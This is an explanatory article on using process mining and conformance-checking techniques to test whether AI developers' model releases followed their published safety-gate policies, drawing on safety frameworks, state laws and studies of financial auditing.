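# Process mining to detect divergence between stated and actual ML deployment workflows

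## Stated and actual release paths, and the records they leave

Process mining techniques reconstruct how an organisation did a piece of work from the time-stamped records its computer systems kept. AI developers publish rules about what must happen before they release a model, and they run software that records much of what did happen. Process mining can be used to compare those rules with those records.

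Suppose a developer requires a named safety officer to sign off on every model before release. The company made forty releases last year, and a board member asks whether all of them were signed off. The officer says yes, and may well be right, but the officer knows only about the releases that came up for signature and would not have heard about one that skipped sign-off. The company's build system, model database and ticket queue may still have records of such a release.

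A *safety gate* is a step that a developer's own rules require before the developer releases a model or a change to one. A *bypass* is a release that reached users, inside or outside the company, without passing a gate that applied to it. The board member wants to know whether any bypasses occurred.

### A typical release

Developers publish their rules and disclose much less about the software behind them. In ordinary machine-learning practice, though, a release runs roughly as follows.

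When a team starts a training run on a cluster of machines, the cluster's job scheduler records when the run began and ended. An experiment tracker (a database of runs) stores the settings, the data version and the location of each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. Someone then picks a checkpoint and enters it in the *model registry*, a database that stores model versions and records changes in their status, such as from "candidate" to "production". A well-kept registry also holds an *artifact digest*, a cryptographic fingerprint that identifies one exact file, because checkpoints with similar names are easy to confuse without it.

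Capability evaluations come next. They test what the model can do, including dangerous things such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Many teams run them in a *CI/CD pipeline*, the automated system that builds, tests and deploys software. The pipeline records each job's start time, end time, status and usually a score. A researcher who runs the same evaluation by hand may leave only a results file in a shared folder.

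Safety review leaves a less detailed record. People read the results, argue about them and ask for more tests, mostly in meetings, documents and chat. The ticketing system, where staff open and close requests, may show only that a review ticket opened on Monday and closed on Thursday. Sign-off leaves even less detail. Companies with an orderly process record a click on an "approve" button, and others have only an email or a line in the minutes.

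Finally, the deployment pipeline puts the model on the servers that handle users' requests. Companies usually do this in stages, with employees first, then a small share of outside traffic, then everyone. Engineers control the stages with feature flags, which determine which users get which version, and the flag system keeps a history of the changes. The release date therefore depends on whose access counts as release. If a gate applies to internal use, a company can bypass it weeks before any customer sees the model.

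Developers also release more than just models. A new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text) can change a model's behaviour immediately, and an engineer can often ship one as an ordinary configuration change. A separate team may own the filters that block dangerous requests and update them on its own schedule. Developers may release a fine-tuned variant (a model given further training for a special purpose) on the basis of the original model's evaluation results, without running the tests again. Each of these can reach users without a new entry in the model registry, so an analyst who starts from the registry will miss some releases.

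### From scattered records to an event log

The raw material of process mining is an *event log*, a table of recorded events in which each row has at least a case, an activity and a timestamp. The *case* is the single thing whose history the analyst follows, here one release. An invented release, R-17, might yield these five rows:

| Case | Activity | Timestamp | Source system |
|---|---|---|---|
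| R-17 | Training run finished | 3 March, 09:12 | Experiment tracker |
| R-17 | Version registered | 3 March, 11:40 | Model registry |
| R-17 | Capability evaluation finished | 9 March, 18:05 | CI/CD pipeline |
| R-17 | Deployment to 5% of users started | 12 March, 10:00 | Deployment pipeline |
| R-17 | Sign-off recorded | 13 March, 16:30 | Ticketing system |

The time-ordered sequence of events for one case is its *trace*. The trace of R-17 contains no safety review, and the sign-off came more than a day after the first outside users got the model. The five rows are consistent with two explanations. The company may have skipped the review and covered up the omission afterwards. Or the review may have taken place in a meeting on 11 March, where the officer approved the release, and somebody remembered to update the ticket two days later.

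The log also looks neater than real records would, because someone has already worked out that an entry in the experiment tracker, a registry version and a ticket all belong to the same release, labelled "R-17".

An analyst can use such a log in two ways. *Process discovery* builds a model of the process from the log alone, with no rules as input. The result is a map that shows common release paths as thick lines and rare ones as thin lines. This is useful for learning how a company works, but it is a weak test of whether the company follows its policy. If every team skips the safety review, the map will look clean and consistent but won't include the review.

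*Conformance checking* starts from the rules instead. The analyst turns the written policy into a *normative model*, a formal version that software can compare with traces. Each difference the software finds between a recorded release and the model is a *deviation*. R-17 would produce two deviations, one for the absent review and one for the late sign-off, though either may not amount to a bypass. Of the techniques, conformance checking bears most directly on the board member's question, but no AI developer has published a trial of it on its own releases.

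### What safety frameworks require before release

An analyst needs rules definite enough to formalise in a normative model. For severe risks, many of the gates come from a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Two current frameworks differ in how much material they provide for such a model.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, gives a Responsible Scaling Officer the duty of approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the company's risk assessments. The officer also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. Anthropic's main safety analysis, the Risk Report, comes out every three to six months and covers many models at once, so it does not accompany each release. The company must provide a separate analysis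 when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

The policy has no fixed list of tests that every model must pass. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, and that it found lists of required controls for future models too rigid. This is reasonable, since a test written two years ago may measure the wrong thing today, but it leaves the analyst with little to formalise. Individual releases require the officer's approval, but most of the other dated requirements apply to reports, so a log that treats each release as a case would not capture them well.

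In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. When OpenAI introduced that version, it said its leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

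The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, exists to meet legal requirements and describes more of the sequence. Before deployment, OpenAI runs covered models through a suite of evaluations with preset performance levels. A model that reaches one of those levels may have entered a new risk tier. OpenAI then weighs other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to elicit dangerous behaviour, and the determination "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI documents why. Otherwise, it does not deploy the model without further mitigations.

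This sequence contains two kinds of gate. The evaluation suite is machine-checkable, because a program can confirm from the records that the tests finished before deployment and ran on the checkpoint that shipped, and whether the scores were above or below the set level. The holistic judgement is a decision by people. A program can check that a record of the decision exists, who made the decision and when, but not whether the decision-makers read the results or were right. The written justification falls in between, since a program can easily verify that it exists but not how good it is.

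Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of how well the company had followed the first version of its policy. Anthropic found that one set of evaluations had finished three days after the end of the three-month interval that the policy allowed, a lapse that timestamps are enough to catch. It also found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, the methods that testers use to draw out a model's best performance, such as letting it make many attempts and keeping the best one. Those evaluations would look normal in an event log, with a completed job and a score. Anthropic judged that all the lapses it found posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance.

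Two commitments in the current policy bear on that need. About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments, which is close to the board member's question. The policy does not specify what records the reviewer will see. Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all critical AI-development activities in one place and have AI analyse them, once AI can automate AI research. The stated uses are finding security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders (including AI systems) and training that departs from the company's published principles for its models. They do not include checking releases against the release policy, but some of the same logs could presumably be used for that.

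### The legal duty to follow one's own framework

Anthropic still describes its scaling policy as voluntary. But since 1 January 2026, a developer can be fined for breaking its own published rules under California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Section 22757.12, in the unofficial copy at AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

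The legislature left the content of the gates mostly to the companies. A framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and mitigations as part of deciding whether to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally, but the law does not prescribe a particular test or approver. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A materially false or misleading statement about compliance is also a violation, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That exception arguably gives a company some reason to check its records before making such a statement.

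Three details of the Californian statute matter when testing compliance from logs. The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a release to employees is not a deployment, even though the developer's framework must cover extensive internal use. Developers must publish a transparency report for new frontier models and "substantially modified" versions, and each developer's framework sets out how it decides what counts as substantial, so a new prompt or filter may not require a report. The statute does not require developers to keep a log of release steps. The only retention period in AGORA's copy is five years, for information that a developer has redacted from its published documents.

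Whether skipping a step breaches the duty also depends on which document the duty covers. For California's SB 53, Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the better-known *Preparedness Framework*. A step that appears only in a voluntary policy can still be a safety gate, so a developer can bypass a gate without breaking its legal framework. OpenAI's legal document refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of the company's deployment governance, and it is unclear whether that reference brings the appendix within the duty to comply.

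New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose much the same duty when its amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026 (PolicyRisk, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same obligation to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. The Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will also be able to add reporting requirements by rule, a broader power than California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services.

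The European Union's approach is less direct. Its AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet those duties. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter commits to adopting and implementing a Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI says it has committed to assessing its framework at least every twelve months and to producing a remediation plan for any non-adherence it identifies. The Code sets no fine for departing from a framework. Penalties come from the Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against these providers since 2 August 2026. Outsiders may also have less to compare a release with, because the document OpenAI publishes for the Code is a summary of its framework.

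Anyone who enforces these duties, or wants to honour them, needs a way to tell whether a release followed the rules. There are three main approaches. Proponents of process mining would reconstruct each release from the logs a company already keeps and compare it with the policy. Proponents of enforcement would have the pipeline block any release that lacks an *attestation*, a signed statement that a given step took place on a given artifact, so that there are few bypasses left to detect. Proponents of human review would have qualified people examine the release decisions. They argue that the most important gates are judgements, and that a timestamp is poor evidence that a judgement was good.

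## How conformance checking finds a skipped step

To find bypasses in logs, software must compare the trace of a release with the company's policy and identify the missing step. Researchers have had methods for this since the 2000s, mostly for business processes such as insurance claims and loan applications. *Process Mining for Python (PM4Py)* (Berti, van Zelst and van der Aalst, 2019) presented a free, open-source library that runs the two best-known techniques, token-based replay and alignments. Still, few organisations check conformance this way. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to heavy computation, the need for a process model that may not exist, and the techniques' focus on the order of steps.

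In an invented five-step policy, a team must register a model version, evaluate it, review the results, obtain sign-off and deploy, in that order. Real policies are messier, but this one is enough to show how the techniques work and where they go wrong.

### The policy as a Petri net

An analyst usually starts by drawing the policy as a *Petri net*. Dunzer and Matzner (2019), in *Conformance checking*, found Petri nets in 28 of the 37 techniques they reviewed. A Petri net has *transitions*, which stand for steps, and *places*, which stand for the states between steps. Here is the five-step policy, with transitions in capitals and places in brackets:

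(start) → REGISTER → (registered) → EVALUATE → (evaluated) → REVIEW → (reviewed) → SIGN OFF → (signed off) → DEPLOY → (end)

A *token*, usually drawn as a black dot, marks how far a release has progressed. Every release begins with one token in "start". A transition can *fire* only if each place leading into it holds a token. When it fires, it consumes one token from each of those places and produces one in each place it leads to. REGISTER therefore moves the token from "start" to "registered", EVALUATE moves it on to "evaluated", and so on. DEPLOY needs a token in "signed off", and only SIGN OFF can put one there. A release conforms if its events fire the transitions in an order the net allows and leave a single token in "end".

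A checklist would be enough for five steps in sequence, but the notation is more useful when steps run in parallel. If the policy allowed a security test to run alongside the review, EVALUATE would produce two tokens, one for each branch, and SIGN OFF would need a token from both. The analyst would not have to list every order in which the two branches might finish.

### Replaying a release with tokens

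Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, set out *token-based replay* in 2008. The software reads a trace and fires the matching transition for each event, even when the net does not allow it. It keeps four counts:

- *Produced* (p) is the number of tokens put into places, including the one in "start".
- *Consumed* (c) is the number of tokens taken out, including the last one, which the software removes from "end".
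- *Missing* (m) is the number of tokens the software had to insert because a step occurred without its precondition.
- *Remaining* (r) is the number of tokens still in the net afterwards.

An inserted token counts as consumed, since a step uses it up, but not as produced. Fitness combines the four counts:

fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

The m/c term lowers the score for steps that happened too early or without the steps they depend on. The r/p term lowers it for states that the release entered but never properly left. A conforming release has p = c = 6 and m = r = 0, so its fitness is 1.

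Suppose a team registers a version, evaluates it and deploys it, with no review and no sign-off. The counts develop as follows:

| Point in the replay | p | c | m | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token placed in "start" | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| REGISTER | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| EVALUATE | 3 | 2 | 0 | |
| DEPLOY | 4 | 3 | 1 | |
| Token removed from "end" | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

After EVALUATE, the only token is in "evaluated". DEPLOY needs a token in "signed off", so the software inserts one and adds 1 to m. Nothing uses the token in "evaluated", so r is 1. Fitness is ½(1 − 1/4) + ½(1 − 1/4) = 0.75. The positions of the two faulty tokens are more informative than the score. One token is left over after evaluation and another is missing just before deployment, so whatever the team skipped lies between those points.

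Suppose the team completes all five steps but signs off after deployment. DEPLOY again lacks its token, and the late sign-off produces a token in "signed off" that no later step consumes. With p = c = 6 and m = r = 1, fitness is 0.83.

These scores are a poor guide to how serious a deviation is. The log for release R-17 showed no review and a sign-off a day after deployment. Without its training event, which the five-step policy does not cover, R-17 has p = c = 5 and m = r = 2, for a fitness of 0.60. If nobody had signed it off, it would have scored 0.75. A late sign-off is presumably better than none, but it lowers the score because it happened without the review it depends on.

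Rozinat and van der Aalst also point out that the metric penalizes a whole series of missing events no more than a single one, since one inserted token bridges the gap. A release that skips only sign-off scores 0.80, and one whose trace contains only the deployment still scores 0.50.

Token replay is simple, and researchers are still applying it in new settings. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) combines it with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. This might interest a developer that wants an outside assessor to check its releases but is reluctant to hand over its logs.

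### Why a high average can hide a bypass

Software can also compute one fitness score for a whole log by adding the counts from every trace before applying the formula. Suppose 98 of a company's 100 releases conformed and the other two skipped both review and sign-off. The releases consumed 98 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 596 tokens in total and produced the same number. Two tokens were missing and two remained, so fitness is 1 − 2/596, or 0.997.

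The company released two models to users without any recorded review, yet its fitness score was 0.997, which would probably reassure a board member who saw it on a dashboard. The score would also round to 0.997 if both releases had gone through every step and the officer had only signed off a few hours late.

A skipped step lowers fitness less as the model gets more detailed. If the analyst adds fifty automated build steps that never fail, the same two releases lower fitness only to 0.9996. Rozinat and van der Aalst describe a similar case in their own paper, although they don't present it as a warning. In their invented log of 1,459 insurance claims, 51 high-value claims went through without the required expert consultation, and fitness was about 0.995.

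Fitness is still useful to an analyst deciding whether a process map is any good, because it measures how well a model and a log match overall. But the board member's question is about individual releases, so the findings need to be too. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026), which checks the behaviour of running software against its design, reports the percentage of traces that conform and identifies the exact operations that caused each failure. For the hundred releases, this would give 98% and a list of the two that failed, with the missing steps next to each. Each rule should also have its own list, so that a company that breaks a minor naming rule in thirty releases and skips safety review in one doesn't have to search through thirty-one deviations to find the skipped review.

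### Alignments

Token replay shows where a trace departs from the model, but the analyst may still have to work out what should have happened. An *alignment* pairs the trace with a complete path through the model. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) describes alignments as the "gold standard" of conformance checking.

Each column of an alignment is a *move*. In a *synchronous move*, the log and the model contain the same step. In a *model move*, the model requires a step that the log does not contain, so the step appears to have been skipped. In a *log move*, the log contains a step that the model does not allow at that point. For the release with no review or sign-off, the alignment is:

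| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | register | evaluate | – | – | deploy |
| Model | register | evaluate | review | sign off | deploy |

The alignment has two model moves, one on review and one on sign-off. This is already better than token replay, which produced a single missing token for the two omissions.

Most traces can be aligned with a model in several ways, so the software assigns each move a cost and chooses the alignment with the lowest total. By default, synchronous moves cost 0 and all others cost 1, which makes the total here 2. Fitness is 1 minus the ratio of this total to the worst-case cost, where no step matches. The worst case here has three log moves and five model moves, so fitness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Token replay gave the same figure by coincidence.

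The costs need not be equal. Schwanen and van der Aalst note that skipping some activities may be harmless while skipping others is disastrous. If the analyst sets the cost of a skipped review or sign-off at 10 each, the total cost rises from 2 to 20, the worst case becomes 26, and fitness falls to 0.23. The alignment stays the same, because a trace with no review or sign-off can't be explained any other way.

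With the late sign-off, changing the costs can change the explanation. Under the default costs, two alignments tie at 2. One has a skipped sign-off before deployment and a superfluous sign-off after it:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | register | evaluate | review | – | deploy | sign off |
| Model | register | evaluate | review | sign off | deploy | – |

The other has a superfluous deployment, then a proper sign-off, then a second deployment that nobody recorded:

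| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | register | evaluate | review | deploy | sign off | – |
| Model | register | evaluate | review | – | sign off | deploy |

An analyst who cares about gates might raise the penalty for a skipped sign-off to 10. The alignment with the skipped sign-off now has a total penalty of 11, while the one with the unrecorded deployment still has a total of 2, so the software picks the unrecorded deployment. The higher penalty has led the software to an explanation in which the violation did not happen, and the report would list an odd deployment record and show sign-off as done.

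The remedy is to set a high penalty for departures from whatever the analyst trusts most. Deployment pipelines usually record deployments reliably, so the penalty should be high for any alignment that disregards a recorded deployment or assumes an unrecorded one. If every log move or model move on DEPLOY also carries a penalty of 10, the explanation with an unrecorded deployment totals 20 and the one with a skipped sign-off totals 11, so the checker selects the skipped sign-off.

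This problem extends beyond five-step policies. *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) notes that a trace may have many possible alignments, even infinitely many. *A Tour in Process Mining*, by van der Aalst, Carmona and colleagues, gives a four-event trace with four different alignments, each with a cost of 3. It also calls alignments "optimistic" because the method always treats the explanation with the fewest deviations as the best. That assumption is sensible for improving a sales process, but an auditor looking for bypasses might prefer the software to list all the lowest-cost explanations, or to run the analysis under more than one set of costs and flag any release whose explanation changes.

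Finding an optimal alignment can also be slow. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for Petri nets in which no place ever holds more than one token, so in practice the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the net. They also show that the problem is tractable for simpler nets, including those like the five-step policy, which have a single token and one place before and after each transition. Slowness is unlikely to be a problem for release policies with a few dozen steps.

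### Models that allow too much

Everything so far assumes that the normative model is strict enough. The *flower model* is the opposite extreme, a net in which any step can happen at any time, any number of times. Every release fits it, so the fitness of the hundred releases would be exactly 1 and the software would find no deviations.

*Precision* is meant to catch this. It is roughly the share of the behaviour the model allows that occurs in the log. Since a model with loops allows infinitely many traces, analysts usually estimate precision step by step. At each point in each trace, the software counts the next steps that occur somewhere in the log after the same history. It then divides the total by the number of next steps the model allows. The flower model allows five next steps at every point, but the releases rarely use more than one, so its precision on the hundred releases is 0.24.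 *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) reports precision alongside fitness because fitness alone is uninformative when a model is permissive.

An analyst is more likely to model an exemption too broadly than to draw a release policy as a flower model. Suppose the policy lets "minor changes" skip review and sign-off, and the analyst draws this as a shortcut from "evaluated" to "signed off" without encoding what counts as minor. The model then allows any release to take the shortcut, so the two releases that skipped both gates replay perfectly and fitness is 1.

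Precision is misleading here because it rises when the log includes the bypasses. With only the 98 ordinary releases in the log, the shortcut would be unused and precision would be 0.83. With the two bypasses added, every route in the model has been used and precision is 1. A model can score perfectly on both measures because it permits exactly the bypasses that took place.

Low precision is also ambiguous. Rozinat and van der Aalst observe that unused behaviour may be a branch for an exceptional situation that didn't arise during the logged period. For example, a company might have a legitimate emergency procedure but no emergencies. It is probably more useful to test the normative model directly by writing a few traces that the policy plainly forbids, such as a deployment with no review, and checking that the software rejects each of them.

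### Rules about people, files and dates

A Petri net forbids anything it does not include, which is awkward when teams legitimately work in many different orders. A *declarative* model instead lists constraints and permits everything that does not break them. The best-known declarative language is Declare. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti, 2015) extends it to cover data and time.

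Declare's *precedence* template expresses the basic gate: B may occur only if A has occurred before. In the temporal logic behind it, G means "at every point in the trace", O means "at this point or an earlier one", and the arrow means "if … then". O_N can stand for the same as O but limited to the last N days. Four plausible release rules then look like this:

| Rule | Constraint | Data needed beyond the order of events |
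|---|---|---|
| Sign-off precedes deployment | G(deploy → O sign-off) | None |
| Approver and author differ | G(sign-off → approver ≠ author) | The identities of both people |
| Evaluated digest equals deployed digest | G(deploy → O(evaluate, same digest)) | The artifact digest on both events |
| Evaluation is under N days old | G(deploy → O_N evaluate) | Timestamps accurate enough to measure the gap |

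Only the sign-off rule can be checked from the order of events. The others need attributes that a minimal event log does not contain, and the digest rule needs the same identifier in two systems that may never have shared one. If a team evaluated one checkpoint and shipped another, the events would still be in the right order. Dunzer and Matzner found in 2019 that most conformance-checking techniques looked only at order and that few used declarative rules, which suggests that off-the-shelf tools of that period would have missed many of these violations.

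A deployment can also pass separate digest and freshness rules without a recent evaluation of the deployed model. Suppose a team evaluated checkpoint A sixty days ago and checkpoint B yesterday, and then deployed A. The digest rule holds because the team evaluated A, and the freshness rule holds for N = 30 because an evaluation finished yesterday. The analyst has to combine the two rules into one, G(deploy → O_N(evaluate, same digest)), which requires a recent evaluation of the file that shipped.

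Under Declare's plain precedence template, one sign-off in March covers every later deployment in the same case, including one in June after further training. The stricter *alternate precedence* template requires a new sign-off between any two deployments, so it would catch the June release. But it would also flag an ordinary staged rollout, in which a single sign-off properly covers the move from 5% of users to everyone. The analyst has to find out which rule the policy requires, and the policy may well not specify.

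Each constraint has an *activation*, the event that triggers it. For the sign-off rule, this is the deployment. If a trace contains no deployment event, the rule is never triggered and counts as *vacuously satisfied*. So if an engineer releases a model by a route that the log doesn't record as a deployment, the release passes every rule that deployment triggers. A useful report therefore gives the number of activations as well as the number of violations. For the hundred releases, it would show 100 activations of the sign-off rule and 2 violations. If the company knows that it made 110 releases, the ten missing activations deserve attention before the two violations do.

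Checking such rules takes little computation. Burattin and colleagues tested their method on artificial logs of up to 5 million events, and its running time grows at worst with the square of the input size. The results still need interpretation. *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining* (2026) applied Declare rules to the records of COVID-19 patients and found that the core clinical rules held, while the deviations were mostly missing admission records and out-of-order timestamps.

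### Checking during a release and afterwards

An analyst can run all these checks on a finished log, perhaps once a quarter. *Streaming* conformance checking applies them to each event as it arrives. For the five-step policy, the software stores each open release's token position. When an event arrives, the software checks whether the net allows that step and immediately reports a deviation if it doesn't.

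R-17 reached 5% of users at 10:00 on 12 March. A quarterly check would find the missing review weeks later, when all users might already have access. A streaming check could raise an alarm within moments of the first deployment event, and someone could stop the rollout at 5%. But it would not prevent that first deployment unless the pipeline waited for the check's result, which would make the check a form of enforcement.

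Live checking has to work with unfinished cases. If a release has an evaluation but no review, the review may have been skipped, or it may still happen. The software can only call the review missing once a step that depends on it has occurred. Precedence rules suit streaming because the software can check whether the review came first as soon as the deployment event arrives. Rules that require a later step can't be resolved at that point. If a policy permits emergency deployments on condition that a review follows within seven days, the rule stays open until the review happens or the seven days pass.

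Late records can also cause false alarms. Suppose the officer signs off at 09:00, the deployment happens at 10:00, and the ticketing system exports its events once a night. A streaming check will raise a false alarm at 10:00 because the sign-off hasn't been exported yet. A check on the finished log, with events sorted by when they took place, will place the sign-off before the deployment. A company could reasonably use both, with streaming checks on the few most important gates and a slower, fuller check of the complete record afterwards.

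### Finding side routes that nobody wrote down

Conformance checking can only test for steps and routes that the analyst thought to include in the model. Before replaying a log, software commonly discards events that match nothing in the model, and this can remove the evidence of a bypass. Rozinat and van der Aalst also discard these events, reasonably, because a log often contains technical detail that the model leaves out on purpose.

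Suppose some engineers release models by changing a feature flag. The normative model has no step for flag changes, so the software drops those events, leaving a trace with a registration and an evaluation but no deployment. With no deployment in the trace, the declarative sign-off rule is vacuously satisfied. Token replay reports a problem because the trace never reaches "end", but it gives the same result for every candidate that the company evaluated and then abandoned, and there may be hundreds of those.

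Process discovery can reveal the flags even if the analyst doesn't know about them in advance. The simplest discovered map draws an arrow from one activity to another if the second directly followed the first in any trace, and labels the arrow with the number of times this happened. A map of the unfiltered log would show an arrow from "evaluation finished" straight to "flag changed". The analyst can then ask what that flag does. If it gives users a new model, the analyst maps flag changes to DEPLOY and reruns the conformance check, and the releases that used this route now appear as deviations.

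Rare routes are easy to lose on such a map. Commercial tools have sliders that hide infrequent activities and arrows, and people use them because the full map is often unreadable. The emergency-department log in *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* had 884 different sequences of events across fewer than 2,000 visits. Van der Aalst and colleagues describe a log of 1,266 orders in which 8 customers paid before the company had sent an invoice. The slider setting determines whether the map shows an arrow for those eight. An analyst looking for bottlenecks can safely hide them, but van der Aalst and colleagues note that the least frequent behaviour may be the most interesting in a fraud investigation. The same is surely true of bypasses, so an analyst looking for them should start with the least frequent arrows.

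A model discovered from the log cannot replace the written policy as the standard. The basic version of the *inductive miner*, a popular discovery algorithm, always produces a model that can replay every trace it was given, including any that skipped review, so checking those traces against the model would not flag the missing step.

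## The case for mining the logs, and its record in auditing and software

Most of the evidence on how these techniques perform with real logs comes from financial auditing. It usually concerns purchasing, in which an employee orders something, a manager approves the order, the goods and an invoice arrive, and the company pays. The approval is a gate, much like a safety review, and companies have similar trouble finding out whether anyone skipped it. Auditors traditionally examine a sample of transactions by hand, and the argument for mining the logs is largely that they shouldn't rely on that sample.

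### Why auditors want the logs

*The case for process mining in auditing* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2013) lists full coverage first among the advantages of process mining, which analyses every transaction and not just a sample. This matters most when violations are rare. Suppose one of a company's forty releases bypassed a gate, and a reviewer picks ten releases at random. The reviewer has a 10/40, or 25%, chance of picking the one that did. With two bypasses in a hundred releases and a sample of 25, the chance of catching at least one is 44%.

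Full coverage is less of an advantage for major model releases than it is in auditing. Audit logs hold thousands of transactions, whereas a small team could read the complete file on each of forty releases in a year. Full coverage is more useful for small changes such as new system prompts, filter updates and feature-flag edits, because a large developer might make thousands of those a year and nobody is likely to review them one by one.

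Process mining also covers only what the systems recorded. Santoro, Revoredo and colleagues (2020) make the same complaint about samples in *Process Mining Techniques in Internal Auditing*, but one lesson from their case study is that an information system should support the whole process. An ML deployment process doesn't meet that condition if its safety review takes place in a meeting.

Logs also differ from ordinary paperwork in that the system records them automatically. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, give the example of an employee, Mike, who enters an invoice for $100 at 8:23 on 12 February and dates it 10 February. At 8:43 his colleague John changes the amount to $120, and at 8:44 John signs it. The finished invoice shows $120, the earlier date and a signature. The log keeps the true date of entry, the original amount and the one-minute gap between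 the change and the signature.

Release records can also contain both dates entered by people and timestamps recorded by systems. If an officer types "11 March" into a sign-off form on 13 March, the form will look fine, and only the ticketing system's timestamp will show the two-day difference. An analyst who builds an event log therefore needs to know how each date was recorded.

Jans and colleagues suggest that the most important benefit may be deterrence, since employees who know that someone analyses the logs have more reason to follow the rules. They argue this by analogy with shop cameras and offer no measurements. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility that the person under audit can alter the log, because that would make any kind of audit vulnerable. It seems fair to assume that most purchasing clerks cannot alter the log, but less safe to assume this of an AI developer's engineers,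 some of whom may administer the pipelines that produce the records.

Proponents see a use for logs even where software already enforces the rules. Purchasing systems can refuse to accept a delivery before someone has released the order, but companies can change this setting, and sometimes need to for efficiency. If an administrator turned it off for one afternoon in March, an auditor who tests it in June will find it on, but the log may still contain that afternoon's transactions with their steps out of order. The same would apply to a release pipeline in which an administrator can suspend a required check.

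The most distinctive advantage of process mining is that it can find routes nobody thought to ask about. Auditors who interview staff tend to hear about the normal way of working, and those who test controls one at a time must first imagine each way around them. *Process Mining*, an article in the accounting firm KPMG's magazine Compact, describes a financial services company that introduced one contract-management system in three countries to standardise its work. The auditors mapped 14,500 contracts with more than 90,000 events and found that the three countries used the system differently. In one of them, most contracts skipped a step called "completed", which the company had not expected.

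This example is also stronger than most because the auditors investigated what caused the differences on the map. They traced them to poor training. Staff had carried their habits over from the old system, and the new system's settings allowed this. The analysis also found breaches of the *four-eyes principle*, the rule that two different people must handle certain pairs of steps. The company then changed the settings and permissions.

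A count of unusual routes is hard to interpret on its own. Jans and Eulerich (2022), in *Process Mining for Financial Auditing*, recommend using discovered maps to decide which processes to audit, but point out that "20 variants per 100 cases" can describe very different situations. One route might account for 81 cases and 19 others for one each, or all twenty routes might have five cases each. With the first pattern, an analyst has 19 unusual releases to investigate, while with the second, the company arguably has no normal release process to use as a comparison.

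### What audits of purchasing found

The most informative test of process mining compared it directly with conventional auditing. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014), in *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, analysed procurement data that a leading global bank's internal auditors had already examined. The researchers found payments that nobody had approved, transactions that broke company-specific procedures, and violations of *segregation of duties*, the rule that one person may not carry out two steps meant to check each other. The internal auditors had detected none of these.

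This is good evidence that mining can add to an existing audit, which is how Jans and colleagues present it. It is weaker evidence that mining could replace the audit, because the comparison does not show how many of the internal auditors' findings mining the logs would have found. The researchers also describe the transactions as ones "that we consider to be audit-relevant information", which is a more modest claim than fraud or proven misconduct.

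*Internal Auditing and Process Mining* describes such an analysis in more detail, using data from the procurement system of a multinational financial services firm in Europe. After interviewing the firm's experts, the researchers settled on seven activities: creating an order, changing it, signing it, releasing it, recording the goods, recording the invoice and paying. They treated each order line as a separate case because payments applied to single lines, even though signatures and releases applied to whole orders.

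The researchers mined 10,000 order lines, and 3,066 of them followed the same path, from creation through signature, release and invoice to payment. Eight paths covered 91% of the lines. One of the common paths had no signature, but the firm allowed that shortcut under certain conditions, so they treated it as something to test rather than a violation.

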